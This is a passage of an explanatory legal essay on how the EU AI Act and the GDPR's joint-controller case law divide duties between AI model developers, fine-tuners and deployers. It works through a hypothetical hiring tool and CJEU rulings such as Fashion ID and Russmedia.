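# Dividing safety duties between developers, fine-tuners and deployers of AI systems

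## The companies behind one AI system and the duties to divide between them

An artificial intelligence (AI) system that ranks job applicants, scores loan requests or reads medical scans is often the work of several companies. One company trains a large model, another trains it further for a particular job, and a third uses the result on people. When the system harms someone, it matters which company should have tested it, which must report the harm to the authorities, and which must answer to the injured person.

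The European Union's AI Act of 2024, which legislators amended in July 2026, assigns duties according to a company's place in the supply chain. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), duties depend on who decides why and how to process personal data. Since 2018, the EU Court of Justice has built up case law on what happens when several parties make that decision together. No comparable case law exists yet for the AI Act, so the data protection cases are a natural place to look for a rule on shared responsibility, though that rule may or may not suit safety duties.

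The *developer* is the company that trains the base model. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine how it responds to an input. A *fine-tuner* adjusts an existing model by training it on a new, usually much smaller, set of data. The *deployer* is the organisation that uses the finished system under its own authority, other than for private purposes. Writers use these names differently. In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) call the fine-tuner the "deployer" and the deployer the "user", because they wanted a word for the company between the developer and the user.

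### A hiring tool from three companies

Suppose developer D trains a general-purpose model, which can do tasks as different as summarising contracts and writing code, and sells access to it. Vendor V fine-tunes D's model on old job applications and their outcomes, and markets the result as a tool that ranks candidates. Employer E licenses the tool for its own vacancies. An older applicant who meets every requirement applies for a job at E. The tool ranks the application near the bottom, E's recruiters read only the top of the list, and the applicant gets a standard rejection.

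Several things could have gone wrong. D's training text may have linked age with outdated skills. V's examples may have come from employers that seldom hired anyone over fifty, so that the fine-tuned model learned to treat an early graduation date as a bad sign. Or the tool may work tolerably for the office jobs V had in mind but badly for the warehouse shift E used it to fill. E also chose where to stop reading applications, which turned a low score into a rejection. Quite possibly, none of these faults would have led to the rejection by itself.

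Which company should have tested the tool for age bias? D could test its model long before anyone thought of using it for hiring, V could test the ranking on sample applications, and only E has the real ones. Who must report the failure, and to which authority? The company that hears of it first may understand it least. And who must answer the applicant, who has dealt only with E and may not know that D or V exists?

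Real chains can be longer. *What the EU AI Act Means for Staffing Businesses*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes a typical staffing chain that includes a platform that matches candidates by algorithm, an outsourcing firm that screens thousands of applicants with AI, and an agency that uses a chatbot for initial questioning. Anahita Valakche, Microsoft's responsible-AI strategist, said the company often fine-tunes several models at once and combines them into different systems, which then interact with other systems. Valakche said regulators should stop picturing a single provider dealing with a single deployer, according to *Joint guidelines on GDPR-AI Act interplay to come soon, EDPS says*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP.

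### What each company can see and what it can change

D knows where its training data came from, holds the model's weights and has the results of its own tests. It can retrain the model, make it refuse certain requests in every product that relies on it, or withdraw a version. But D does not see the hiring itself. If V runs the model on its own servers, D sees nothing after handing it over. If V calls the model through D's interface, D's machines process the applications, but D does not learn what E did with the rankings.

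V chose the fine-tuning examples and knows what it designed the tool to do. How much of the model V can see depends on how D supplies it. If D publishes the weights, V can download, inspect and alter them. If the model is closed, V uploads its examples to a fine-tuning service and gets access to an adjusted model, but not to its weights. In both cases, V usually cannot see D's original training data, but it can change its own examples, the ranking criteria, the filters around the model and the instructions it gives to E. Reed and colleagues observe that companies in V's position are often smaller and less technically capable than developers, yet they customise the model for the settings where harm occurs.

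E sees the applicants, the vacancy and the eventual hire. It can move the cut-off, have a recruiter read the low-ranked files, or stop using the tool, but it cannot change the model itself. E also learns how the people it hired turned out but not how the people it rejected would have done, so a wrongful rejection leaves little trace in its records.

Other companies may stand between these three. Cloud services such as Microsoft's Foundry and Amazon's Bedrock host models from outside developers and let customers use, and sometimes fine-tune, them over the internet. *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) points out that these customers have a contract with the host and may have none with the developer. The host controls the machines and can cut off access, but it did not train an outside developer's model and does not choose the applicants. A system builder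 builds a model into a product with its own interface and safety filters. Microsoft does this with OpenAI's GPT models in Copilot, whereas OpenAI is both developer and system builder for ChatGPT. If V built its tool on a product like Copilot, it would send its questions about the model to a supplier that may also lack full information about it.

The parts of an AI system can change over time. V might fine-tune the model once and test carefully, but the tool also consults a database of job descriptions that changes every day. Schnurr also describes AI agents, which carry out tasks by calling other software and connect to outside web services only at the moment of use. The owner of such a service may not know that it has become part of a hiring decision.

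Reed and colleagues conclude that no one in the chain fully understands how the system works. They give three reasons why the organisation at the end of the chain may not know about a risk. A supplier may know of the risk but keep it confidential for commercial reasons, or may have created it without noticing. The risk may also come from the way several companies' components interact, and so appear only once the system is in use. A duty to share information deals well enough with confidentiality, but it does little about risks from interaction, because there is no information about them to share before the system is used.

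Reed and colleagues would divide responsibility according to each company's contribution to the risk, its knowledge, its control and its capacity to prevent harm, while keeping the organisation that uses the AI as the primary responsible party. Microsoft, which sells models and cloud services, funded their project and was among the companies that gave support or input to the series in which Schnurr's paper appeared. The account of what each company can see doesn't depend on Microsoft's involvement, because it follows from how the companies supply the technology, but the choice of the user as the primary party is more open to argument.

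### Two legal vocabularies

Under the GDPR, a *controller* decides why and how to process personal data, and processing covers nearly anything one can do with data, from collection to deletion. A *processor* handles the data on a controller's behalf and under its instructions. Parties that decide together are *joint controllers*, under a test that the Court of Justice has developed case by case. A company's role depends on the particular processing activity, so it can be the controller of an applicant's CV for one use and a processor of the same CV for another. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, applies this approach to AI training data. Under its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a consultation draft from July, the role of each organisation that helps to collect the data depends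 on the facts of each processing activity.

The AI Act uses a different pair of terms, *provider* and *deployer*. Article 3 of the amended Act, which Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* reprints from the official consolidated text, defines a provider as a company that develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and then places it on the market, or puts the system into service, under its own name or trademark. The definition applies whether or not the company charges. Fabiano (2025), in *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act*, infers that the name on the system determines who the provider is, regardless of who wrote the code, so a company cannot avoid being the provider by outsourcing the technical work. Putting into service includes supply for one's own use, so an employer that commissioned a ranking tool and ran it in-house under its own name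 would be both provider and deployer. Deployer has the meaning already given, in which Fabiano reads "authority" as the power to decide whether, when and how to use the system.

A provider's duties depend on what it provides. A *general-purpose AI model* can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and other companies can build it into many different systems. D's model is one. Lawmakers added a separate chapter of rules for such models late in the negotiations over the Act. A *high-risk system* is an AI system that is itself a regulated product or a safety component of one, or that has a purpose on the Act's list of sensitive uses. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, note that most of the Act's substantive obligations apply only to high-risk systems. *Interplay EU AI Act and GDPR*, a guide by the law firm Osborne Clarke, lists tools that filter job applications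 or evaluate candidates among high-risk uses. V's tool is one of these. The classification depends on the intended purpose, meaning the use for which the provider says the system is meant, so D's model does not become a high-risk system merely because someone could build a hiring tool on it.

On the simplest reading of the example, D is the provider of a model, V is the provider of a high-risk system and E is its deployer. Schnurr raises the possibility that V also becomes the provider of the fine-tuned model. The roles are different under the GDPR. E is probably the controller for the ranking, because it decides to rank its applicants. V is a processor if it runs the tool strictly on E's instructions, but if it keeps the applications to improve its product for other customers, it becomes a controller for that use because it has chosen the purpose itself. D is probably the controller for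 the personal data in its training set, whatever its part in the ranking.

V may therefore have the subordinate role under the GDPR but the heaviest duties under the AI Act, while E has the main responsibility under the GDPR and lighter duties under the Act. The roles differ because the laws have different purposes. Fazlioglu (2026), in *EU AI Act*, describes the Act as product safety regulation that incorporates a concern for individual rights, and the GDPR as a law that directly enshrines fundamental rights. Product safety law requires a manufacturer to answer for the product's design. Data protection law is centred on the person whose data are at stake, and can apply to anyone who takes part in decisions about those data.

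A company must work out its role under both the GDPR and the AI Act, because Article 2(7) of the amended AI Act leaves the GDPR unaffected, apart from special provisions on correcting bias and on supervised testing schemes. British practice gives an idea of what this involves for a vendor. The UK Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces a closely related data protection law, expects recruitment-tool suppliers that are controllers to document how they will handle each individual right within the tool. According to Technology's Legal Edge (2026), the office also found that many of the impact assessments it examined lacked a detailed map of how data flow through the AI system. The European Commission and the EDPB have been preparing joint guidelines on how the GDPR and the AI Act apply together. In June 2026, IAPP (2026) reported that a first draft could come soon and a final version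 by the end of the year.

### Where the AI Act stands in December 2026

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts start to apply on different dates. The rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), and most of the remaining rules followed on 2 August 2026. The high-risk rules were due to apply on that date too, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it came into force on 27 July 2026. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with a listed sensitive use and from 2 August 2028 to systems in regulated products. The 2027 date covers AI in employment, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms.

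The main reason for the delay was that the technical standards were late. Providers can show that they meet the high-risk requirements by following harmonised standards, which the Commission requested from the European standards bodies in May 2023. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. One standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, when the rest were still in development. Several national authorities were not in place either, and the European Parliament and Council reasoned that keeping the original date would have raised companies' costs without justification. The Omnibus also weakened the duty to make staff competent in AI, banned systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, and specified what help one company in the chain owes another.

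Under a transitional rule, if V lawfully puts the first copy of its tool on the EU market before 2 December 2027, it may keep selling copies of the same type and model after that date without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. The exemption also covers E, because it extends to everyone who operates the system. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030. Two applicants rejected on the same day in 2028 by similar tools could therefore have different protection, depending on when each vendor made its first sale.

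If the applicant is rejected in December 2026, the model rules apply to D, but the high-risk duties do not yet apply to V or E. The GDPR, which has applied since May 2018, covers any of the three companies that acts as a controller or processor of the applicant's data.

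## How the EU Court of Justice decides who jointly controls data

Under Article 4(7) of the GDPR, D, V or E is a controller of the applicant's data if it determines, "alone or jointly with others", why and how the data is processed (the "purposes and means"). The 1995 directive that the GDPR replaced used the same words, but the EU Court of Justice (CJEU) said little about them until 2018. National courts then began to ask it about organisations that took part in processing without running it, such as a company with a Facebook page or a trade body that wrote technical rules. The CJEU answered in six main judgments between 2018 and 2025.

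All six judgments are preliminary rulings, in which a national court asks what EU law means, the CJEU answers, and the national court then decides the dispute. The CJEU therefore often writes only that a company "appears" to be a controller, and leaves the national court to check the facts. The first three judgments interpret the old directive. *Fashionably late*, a post on the barristers' blog Panopticon, predicted that the principles in those judgments would apply equally under the GDPR, and the later judgments did apply them.

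### A fan page and notes from the doorstep

Wirtschaftsakademie Schleswig-Holstein, a German company that offers courses, had a fan page on Facebook. Facebook stored a cookie on each visitor's device, containing a unique code that stayed active for two years. It turned the data into anonymous statistics about visitors and gave them to the company free of charge, on non-negotiable terms. In November 2011 the regional data protection authority ordered the company to deactivate the page, because neither the company nor Facebook had told visitors about the data collection. The company objected that it had not commissioned Facebook's processing and could not influence it.

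The CJEU ruled against the company in June 2018. It found that Facebook primarily decided why and how to process the data, but that the company took part in the decision by setting parameters for the statistics. According to the court's press release, *The administrator of a fan page on Facebook is jointly responsible* (2018), a page's administrator could ask for figures on visitors' age, sex, relationships, occupation, purchases and location, which helped it decide where to make special offers or hold events. By asking for these figures, the administrator was also asking Facebook to process the data behind them. Using somebody else's platform did not exempt the administrator from its data protection duties.

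The company had little influence, since it could only choose from categories that Facebook had designed or close the page. The CJEU held that this was enough for joint responsibility, reasoning that joint responsibility would protect visitors more completely. Ever since, it has given the same reason for defining controllers broadly.

In *Jehovan todistajat*, a Finnish case decided five weeks later, Jehovah's Witnesses who preached from door to door made notes about the people they visited, without their knowledge or consent, for use on later visits. The notes included names, addresses, religious beliefs and family circumstances. The religious community argued that it did not require the notes and never saw them, but it organised, coordinated and encouraged the preaching, and drew up maps to divide the areas among its members. The CJEU held that the community was a joint controller with the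 members who preached, even without access to the notes and without proof that it had given written instructions.

The judgment also set out the test that the CJEU still uses. As *Fashion ID* (2019) restates it, anyone who influences the processing for their own purposes, and so takes part in determining its purposes and means, may be a controller. Joint controllers may be involved at different stages and to different degrees, so they need not bear equal responsibility.

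### The Like button

Fashion ID, an online clothes shop, put Facebook's "Like" button on its website. As soon as a visitor opened the page, the button caused their browser to send data to Facebook Ireland, including their IP address (the number that identifies a device's internet connection). This happened whether or not the visitor clicked the button or had a Facebook account. A German consumer association sued the shop, which argued that it had no influence over what the browser sent or what Facebook did with it.

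On the means of processing, the CJEU found that the shop had embedded the button knowing that it collected and transmitted visitors' data. The shop therefore had "a decisive influence" over the collection and transmission, which would not have occurred without the button. On the purposes, the shop wanted its goods to be more visible on Facebook, and Facebook wanted data for its own commercial use. These aims differed, but the same transmission served both, and the CJEU treated the data as Facebook's reward for giving the shop publicity. It concluded that the two had jointly determined both the purposes and the means.

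The CJEU then limited the shop's responsibility. Processing can involve several operations, and a party is a joint controller only for those whose purposes and means it helps to determine. The shop was a joint controller for collecting the data and transmitting them to Facebook. It was not a controller for what Facebook did with the data afterwards, because it seemed "impossible" that the shop had determined the purposes and means of that use. The CJEU left open whether national law might make the shop liable for the later use on some other ground.

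The limit solved a practical problem that the German court had raised. If the shop had to inform visitors about everything that followed, it would have to describe processing whose scope and purpose it did not know, which would in practice prevent websites from embedding other companies' content. Under the judgment, the shop has to inform visitors only about the collection and transmission. Where the law requires consent, the shop must obtain it, because a visit to its site starts the processing and consent given later to Facebook would come too late. That consent also covers only the collection and transmission. If the parties rely instead on a legitimate interest, another legal ground for processing, each must have one.

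Visitors can hold a second company, the shop, responsible for collecting their data. But the shop can meet all its duties without telling them how Facebook will use that data, which may well be what they most want to know.

### An app without a buyer and a standard for consent

In spring 2020 Lithuania's health minister told the national public health centre, *Nacionalinis visuomenės sveikatos centras*, to arrange for an IT system to register and monitor people exposed to Covid-19. The centre chose a private company to develop a mobile app and discussed with it which questions to include. The company released the app in April, with a privacy policy that named both the company and the centre as controllers. The centre never bought the app, for lack of money, and later argued that it was not responsible for users' data.

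In December 2023 the CJEU held that a body that commissions an app may be a controller if, in doing so, it helped determine the purposes and means of the processing. This applies even if the body handled no data, did not agree to particular processing operations or to the app's release, and did not acquire the app. It does not apply if, before the release, the body expressly objected to making the app public and to the processing. The court also made clear that joint control does not require an agreement between the parties. They may decide together or separately, provided that separate decisions complement each other and have a tangible effect on the purposes and means.

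IAB Europe, a Belgian non-profit association that represents publishers, online shops and marketing companies, is further removed from the data. Many of its members trade advertising space through automated auctions, which take place while a web page loads and use profiles of the person viewing it. IAB Europe wrote a framework of rules to help its members comply with the GDPR in these auctions. Under the framework, a user's answer to a website's consent request becomes a string of characters, which advertising companies read to find out what the user has accepted. A cookie on the user's device allows the string to be linked to the user's IP address. IAB Europe could not see the data its members processed and could not make that link without outside help.

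In *IAB Europe v Gegevensbeschermingsautoriteit* (2024), reported by ICLR, the CJEU nevertheless found that IAB Europe appeared to influence the processing for its own purposes and to determine, jointly with its members, the purposes and means of that processing. The framework served the association's interest in keeping the advertising trade going. It contained binding technical rules and detailed rules on storing and passing on the string, and IAB Europe could suspend members that broke them. An organisation can therefore become a joint controller by writing a standard that others apply.

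In *IAB Europe v Gegevensbeschermingsautoriteit* (2024), the CJEU again limited joint control to particular operations. It distinguished a website's recording of a user's preferences in a string from later processing, in which companies rely on those preferences to pass data on or show personalised advertisements. According to the operative part of the judgment, the association's joint control "does not extend automatically" to this later processing. IAB Europe would be a controller of it only if someone showed that the association had also influenced its purposes and means. In May 2025 the Brussels Market Court, which had to decide the dispute itself, held IAB Europe responsible for the processing of preferences under its framework but not for the processing in the advertising auctions.

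Kristof Van Quathem, the association's lawyer, told the newsletter Privacy Laws & Business, in *Court of Justice rules on IAB Europe's role in real time bidding*, that the CJEU had taken an expansive view of the association's role. He found it disappointing that a sector organisation was treated as determining the purposes of processing. Criticism from the losing side's lawyer is to be expected, but his point has some force, because a trade body that writes careful rules for its members now takes on more responsibility than one that leaves them to work out compliance alone.

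### The false advertisement

On 1 August 2018 an unidentified person placed an advertisement on publi24.ro, a Romanian classified-advertisement site owned by Russmedia Digital. The advertisement falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included photographs of her and her telephone number. Russmedia removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other websites had already copied it. A court in Cluj-Napoca awarded her €7,000. On appeal, a second court ruled for Russmedia because it merely hosted other people's content. The Court of Appeal then asked the CJEU for a ruling.

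The CJEU's *Russmedia Digital og Inform Media Press* (judgment of 2 December 2025, Danish version) accepts that it was mainly the advertiser who determined the purposes and means of the processing. Russmedia had no actual influence on the text and did not know that it was false. But the advertisement reached the public only through Russmedia's site, and Russmedia published advertisements for its own commercial purposes, beyond the service it gave advertisers. The CJEU inferred those purposes from the site's terms of use, in which Russmedia reserved the right to distribute, reproduce, alter and translate the content, to transfer it to partners, and to delete it without giving a reason.

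Russmedia did not share the advertiser's wish to harm the woman, but the CJEU found that it had taken part in determining a different purpose, which was to make the data in the advertisement available to internet users in order to exploit the publication. By letting people advertise anonymously, Russmedia had also made it easier to publish someone's data without consent. An operator takes part in determining the means of processing when it sets the target audience, layout, duration or headings of advertisements, or organises how the site classifies them.

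According to the CJEU's press release on *Russmedia Digital and Inform Media Press* (2025), an operator must identify advertisements containing sensitive data before publication and check whether the advertiser is the person described. If the advertiser is someone else, the operator must refuse publication unless the person described has explicitly consented or another GDPR exception applies. It must also take measures against unlawful copying by other sites, and it cannot avoid these duties by invoking EU law's liability exemption for hosts.

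### Working through the test

The six judgments yield a test for new cases. Suppose a football league dictates which injuries its clubs record, in what form, and how long they keep the records. The clubs enter their players' injuries in an app run by a software firm. The firm stores the records for the clubs and later uses them to develop an insurance product that it sells to other customers.

A court would first separate recording and storing the injuries from developing the insurance product. A party may be a joint controller for the first set of operations but not the second, so asking who controls "the injury data" in general would not help.

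For each set, the court looks at who actually influences the processing. The league influences it through its rules, even if those rules declare the clubs solely responsible. A contract or privacy policy can be evidence of influence, as Russmedia's terms of use were, but the parties cannot choose their legal status by declaring it. A party can be a joint controller without having given written instructions.

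The influence must also serve the party's own purposes. The league has its own purpose in the recording because it wants to compare injuries across seasons. Like V in the hiring example, the software firm is a processor while it stores the records on the clubs' instructions and a controller once it uses them for its own insurance product. Joint controllers need not have the same purpose. In *Fashion ID* one party wanted publicity and the other wanted data, and in *Russmedia* the site operator was a joint controller with someone whose malicious aim it did not share.

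A joint controller must use its influence to help determine both why and how the data is processed. The league does both when it requires the records for its comparison and decides their content and duration. The CJEU has required little to show that a party helped determine the means. Embedding a button was enough in one case, and in *Russmedia* the court found that the operator helped determine the means by making its marketplace available to the advertiser.

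The league and the clubs can be joint controllers without making a decision together. The league writes the form, and each club decides to play in the league and fill in the form. The CJEU confirmed in *Russmedia* that such converging decisions are sufficient if they complement each other and tangibly affect the purposes and means of processing. The league may be a joint controller even if it never sees a player's record.

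If the clubs gave the records to the firm for its insurance work in return for a cheaper app, they would probably control that disclosure jointly with the firm, as the clothes shop did with Facebook. They would not control the firm's later work on the product unless they helped decide the purposes and means of that work.

The court considers the degree of responsibility only after all this. A club that enters and reads the records every week might bear more responsibility than a league that wrote the form. The CJEU tells national courts to look at all the relevant circumstances, but has provided no scale for weighing them. A party's smaller role can reduce its own duties without reducing what a victim may claim from it. The GDPR requires joint controllers to set out their duties in an arrangement. That requirement follows from joint control, so parties without an arrangement may still be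 joint controllers. The CJEU has yet to decide whether joint controllers must publish the essence of the arrangement online or may supply it on request. A Düsseldorf court referred that question in April 2026, as reported in PPC Land's *German court asks CJEU* (2026).

### Inseparable processing

The idea of converging decisions is difficult to apply because almost any two companies that do business together take decisions that complement each other, and most of them do not control each other's data. The European Data Protection Board tried to draw the line in its *Guidelines 07/2020* on the concepts of controller and processor, finalised in July 2021. Under the guidelines, an important criterion is whether the processing would be impossible without both parties' participation in determining purposes and means, so that each party's processing is inseparable from the other's.

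The guidelines illustrate this with a holiday booking. A travel agency sends a customer's details to an airline and a hotel chain, which make the reservations. Each business processes the details for its own activity and by its own means, so each is a separate controller. If the three set up a common booking platform and agree on which data to store, how to allocate reservations and who may see the information, they become joint controllers for the platform. Each remains the sole controller for its other processing, such as its own staff records. Under the guidelines, passing data along a chain does not by itself create joint control. Nor does using the same database, if each party can process its data independently for its own ends.

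The European Data Protection Board distinguishes essential from non-essential means of processing data. Essential means are closely linked to the purpose of the processing. They cover which data to process, whose data they are, how long to keep them, and who has access. Only a controller may decide these, but a processor may decide non-essential matters, such as which software to use or the details of security measures, without becoming a controller.

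The criterion of inseparability fits the Like button well, because the button's data could not have reached Facebook from the shop's site unless the shop had embedded it. It fits *Jehovan todistajat* less well, because a preacher could have made notes without the community's encouragement, and the CJEU relied on the organised activity in which the notes were used. The guidelines bind neither the CJEU nor national courts, and when the CJEU described converging decisions in 2023, it required a tangible effect, not inseparability. Meeting the Board's criterion is therefore best read as strong evidence of joint control. If the processing is separable, a company has a good argument that it is a separate controller, but it cannot be sure that a court will agree.

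### A definition that catches almost everyone

The best-known warning about this case law came from inside the CJEU. An Advocate General is an independent adviser who proposes a solution to the judges, and Michal Bobek held that office in *Fashion ID*. In his opinion of December 2018, he asked what would follow if making the processing possible were enough for joint control. An internet access provider makes it possible for a website to collect data, and so does the electricity company. Bobek did not think that either should be a joint controller, but he could not find in the earlier judgments a clear reason why not. He also worried that if everyone were responsible, no one would be in practice, because the party that ought to answer could hide behind the others. Several academic editors of the journal *International Data Privacy Law* put the complaint into the title of a 2019 editorial,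 *At this rate, everyone will be a [joint] controller of personal data!*

Bobek also proposed a remedy for the problem he criticized, which was to limit joint control to particular operations. The CJEU adopted this limit and acknowledged that it came from his opinion. The requirement that a joint controller have its own purpose also excludes the electricity company, because it sells power in the same way whatever its customers do with it and has no aim of its own in their processing of personal data.

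The limit reduces what each controller must answer for, but not the number of controllers. After *Fashion ID*, every organisation that embeds a similar button may be a joint controller, whatever its size. Its responsibility is narrow, but it still has to give notice, have a legal ground and make an arrangement with a far larger company whose terms it cannot change. Panopticon describes matching duties to a controller's operations as a subtle and often difficult part of data protection law.

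Much also depends on where a court divides one operation from the next, and the judgments give no general method for doing so. In the IAB Europe case, the CJEU separated the recording of preferences from their use, although websites record preferences so that advertisers can use them. In *Russmedia*, it treated the publication of the advertisement as the processing at issue and held that the advertiser and the operator were both controllers of it. A law-firm comment on LexBlog, *CJEU ruling heralded as "landmark" GDPR judgment*, objects that the judges did not clearly distinguish the advertiser's placement of the advertisement from the operator's later processing for its own ends. The judgment's section on who is a controller cites *Fashion ID* three times for the broad definition, but never for the limit. This omission does not abolish the limit, since the dispute concerned a publication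 in which both parties took part, but it makes the limit a less dependable defence when one party's activity leads directly into another's.

The term "controller" is broad even when only one party controls the data. Albrecht (2026), in *EuGH*, reports that on 5 November 2026, in case C-205/25, the CJEU held that a data protection authority is the controller of personal data it processes when handling complaints, and must therefore answer a request for access to them. The case did not involve joint control, so the test for it remains as it stood after *Russmedia*.

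The criticism is right that the case law treats many organisations with little power over the processing as controllers. It is partly wrong about the consequences, because most of these organisations are responsible for only a small part of the processing. Whether that is fair depends on what being a controller entails, and *Russmedia* went well beyond the earlier cases on that point.

### How far *Russmedia* reaches

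Many lawyers read the 2025 Russmedia judgment broadly. Fritz and Pfleger (2025), in *CJEU in Russmedia Digital*, predicted effects far beyond the facts of the case. Linklaters' *Does Russmedia mean indeterminate liability for online platforms* points out that the same reasoning could apply to ordinary social media posts, and asks whether a network would have to check with both people mentioned in a celebratory post. Greenberg Traurig's *CJEU's Russmedia Decision Expands Platform Controller Duties Under GDPR* finds no fundamentally new principles in the judgment, but expects it to change how platforms that host users' content must handle data protection.

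On the narrow reading, the outcome depended on Russmedia's own conduct and the seriousness of the harm. The comment on LexBlog emphasises the broad terms of use, the anonymous advertising and the sensitive nature of the data, and notes that another site may be organised differently. Reed Smith's *The ECJ's Russmedia judgment* suggests that platforms which claim fewer rights over users' content may not be controllers. The Advocate General in the case, Maciej Szpunar, had considered even Russmedia only a processor of the data in the advertisements, not a controller. In his view, the advertiser alone decided the purpose of the processing.

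In *Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity* (2025), Lorna Woods, a law professor at the University of Essex, takes a position between these. She sees the judgment as a development of *Fashion ID*, not a "bolt out of the blue". She notes that many sites have similarly broad terms, allow anonymous posts and earn advertising revenue from users' content. The judgment doesn't make clear how many of these features a site must have to be a controller, but Woods thinks the judges seem to list them as alternatives, any one of which would be enough.

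Separating the operator's status as a controller from its duties resolves much of the disagreement between the broad and narrow readings. The Court held that Russmedia was a controller because of its commercial purposes and its control over how advertisements appear, which most commercial platforms also have. The sensitivity of the woman's data played no part in that reasoning, but it does explain the duties. The checks before publication apply to advertisements with sensitive data and would not automatically apply to one for a used bicycle. The broad reading is therefore more convincing on status, and the narrow reading is a good guide to the duties.

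A platform's best argument against joint controller status concerns purpose. The CJEU repeated that a controller must act for its own purposes, and it cited Russmedia's terms of use as the evidence that Russmedia did. A site that published advertisements only as a service to advertisers, and kept no right to exploit them, could argue that it had no purpose of its own. It could not rely on having had no say in the text, because the court rejected that argument for any marketplace operator.

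## Who controls personal data when a model is trained, fine-tuned and used

The CJEU has not yet applied its test for joint control to a generative AI model. According to Pliauškaitė, in *Notes from the IAPP Europe*, the first generative AI case to reach the court concerns press publishers' rights, and as of November 2026 it had reached only the stage of an Advocate General's opinion. Guidance on the hiring tool therefore has to come from data protection authorities, whose views matter in practice but do not bind the courts.

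Like the CJEU, the authorities judge each operation separately. The hiring tool involves five operations: D collects training data, D trains the base model, V fine-tunes it, the tool ranks E's applicants, and D or V may later use those applications to improve its own product. A company has a role under the GDPR only where it deals with personal data. If V fine-tuned the model only on invented applications, it would normally have no role at that stage.

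### Collecting data and training the base model

D decided to build a model and chose what to train it on, so it is the controller for both collection and training. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, gives the example of a company that trains a chatbot's language model on publicly available web data. The company is a controller because it chose the purpose, which was to offer a chatbot, and selected the data.

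V and E had no part in those choices. In its 2024 *Generative AI fifth call for evidence*, the UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) reasoned that companies with no practical sight or understanding of the original training data are unlikely to control its selection.

If D hires a contractor to build the dataset and gives it sufficiently detailed written instructions, the CNIL still regards D as the controller. If D downloads a dataset that another organisation has put online, the two are in principle controllers of separate processing. In the CNIL's example, a public body publishes property data and a company uses it to train a system that predicts the local property market. The public body is responsible for publishing the data and the company for using it, although the public body may attach conditions to reuse. According to the law firm Fieldfisher's summary of the CNIL's position,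 joint control arises when several controllers build a database for a purpose they have defined together.

The EDPB's draft guidelines on web scraping cover companies that scrape data for training, hire someone to do it, or reuse a dataset that a data broker has scraped. They leave out brokers that only hold datasets for others and do not intend to train a model.

Even a sole controller's duties may depend on what it can do. Large-scale scraping tends to pick up sensitive data, such as people's health or religion, which the GDPR in principle prohibits companies from processing. The draft guidelines draw on a CJEU judgment on search engines, in which the operator's duty extended only as far as its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". Jameson explains in *Mind the gap* that a developer could rely on this limit only if its processing resembles a search engine's, the collection was unintentional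 and hard to foresee, and the developer takes measures against spreading the data.

### Fine-tuning and whose purpose it serves

Sweden's data protection authority, IMY, examined fine-tuning in detail during a three-month pilot with Eggsplain, a Swedish company that supplies servers and an app store of AI applications built on other companies' models. IMY's specialists in law, AI and information security advised Eggsplain orally. *Ansvarsroller enligt GDPR vid finjustering av AI-applikationer* (2026), published in June, presents the results for other companies to use. The pilot covered three phases of Eggsplain's service: installing hardware, supplying and fine-tuning applications, and providing ongoing services such as support and updates.

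A supplier that installs a server normally has no role under the GDPR, but it can become a processor if it moves a customer's databases or logs onto the server. Its role in ongoing services also depends on the task. It is normally a processor when it answers support requests on a customer's behalf, but normally a controller when it analyses old requests to improve its own help desk.

For fine-tuning, IMY asks whose purpose the work serves. A supplier that fine-tunes a model on its own initiative, to sell the result to many customers, is normally the controller. It decides that the model needs adjusting, which data to use and what to do with the result. If a customer orders the fine-tuning for its own purposes and gives the instructions, the customer is normally the controller and the supplier is a processor. The two are joint controllers if they decide together why and how to process the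 data, for example in a development project that both steer, but not merely because they share a commercial interest.

V built its ranking tool for the whole market, so it is the controller for the old applications it trained on. The CNIL also considers a provider to be the controller when it adjusts a pre-trained model with a dataset it put together on its own initiative. V would still be the controller if it already held the applications for some other reason. In another example, a streaming platform trains a recommendation system on customer data it first collected to run the service, and the CNIL treats the training as new processing with its own purpose.

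The roles are harder to settle if E orders its own version. Under IMY's approach, the customer typically states the purpose, selects or supplies the data, says what to optimise the model for and sets the limits of training and testing. The supplier may choose tools, working methods and some technical settings. The legal website datenrecht.ch doubts that anyone can draw such precise distinctions in practice.

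Suppose E hands over ten years of personnel files and asks for a tool that finds people who will stay. V then picks the fields to use, decides what counts as a successful hire and judges when the model is good enough. E has set the purpose, but V has made most of the choices that could introduce age bias, and it would be hard to call those choices technical settings. In a similar example from the ICO, a consultancy that analyses a customer's search queries could be a joint controller if the customer's instructions are so general that the consultancy relies heavily on its own judgement. A supplier is therefore less likely to be a mere processor when its customer knows little about AI, whatever the contract calls the supplier.

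The Swedish law firm Fylgia warns in *Who is responsible for personal data when an AI model is fine-tuned?* (2026) that a standard agreement describing the supplier as a processor for everything may be insufficient. If a supplier first adapts a tool for a customer and then agrees with that customer to develop it further for others, IMY, Sweden's data protection authority, would assess the further development separately. The supplier could be a processor for the original work and a joint controller for the further development.

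D's role in V's fine-tuning depends on where it happens. If V downloads published weights and trains on its own computers, D never handles the applications, and the ICO would probably regard V as a separate controller. If V uploads the applications to D's fine-tuning service, the ICO considers D most likely a processor for the data it receives, provided that D acts on V's behalf and V can verify D's guarantees. But if V has no meaningful influence on the main decisions during fine-tuning, and the two companies' purposes and means are inextricably linked, the ICO would treat them as joint controllers.

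### Answering queries with a closed model

When E uses the finished tool, IMY's starting point supports treating E as the controller, and V as a processor if V runs the tool for E. If E runs the tool itself and V handles no applications, V has no role. The regulators and the industry disagree mainly about D's role when the tool sends each application to a closed model on D's computers.

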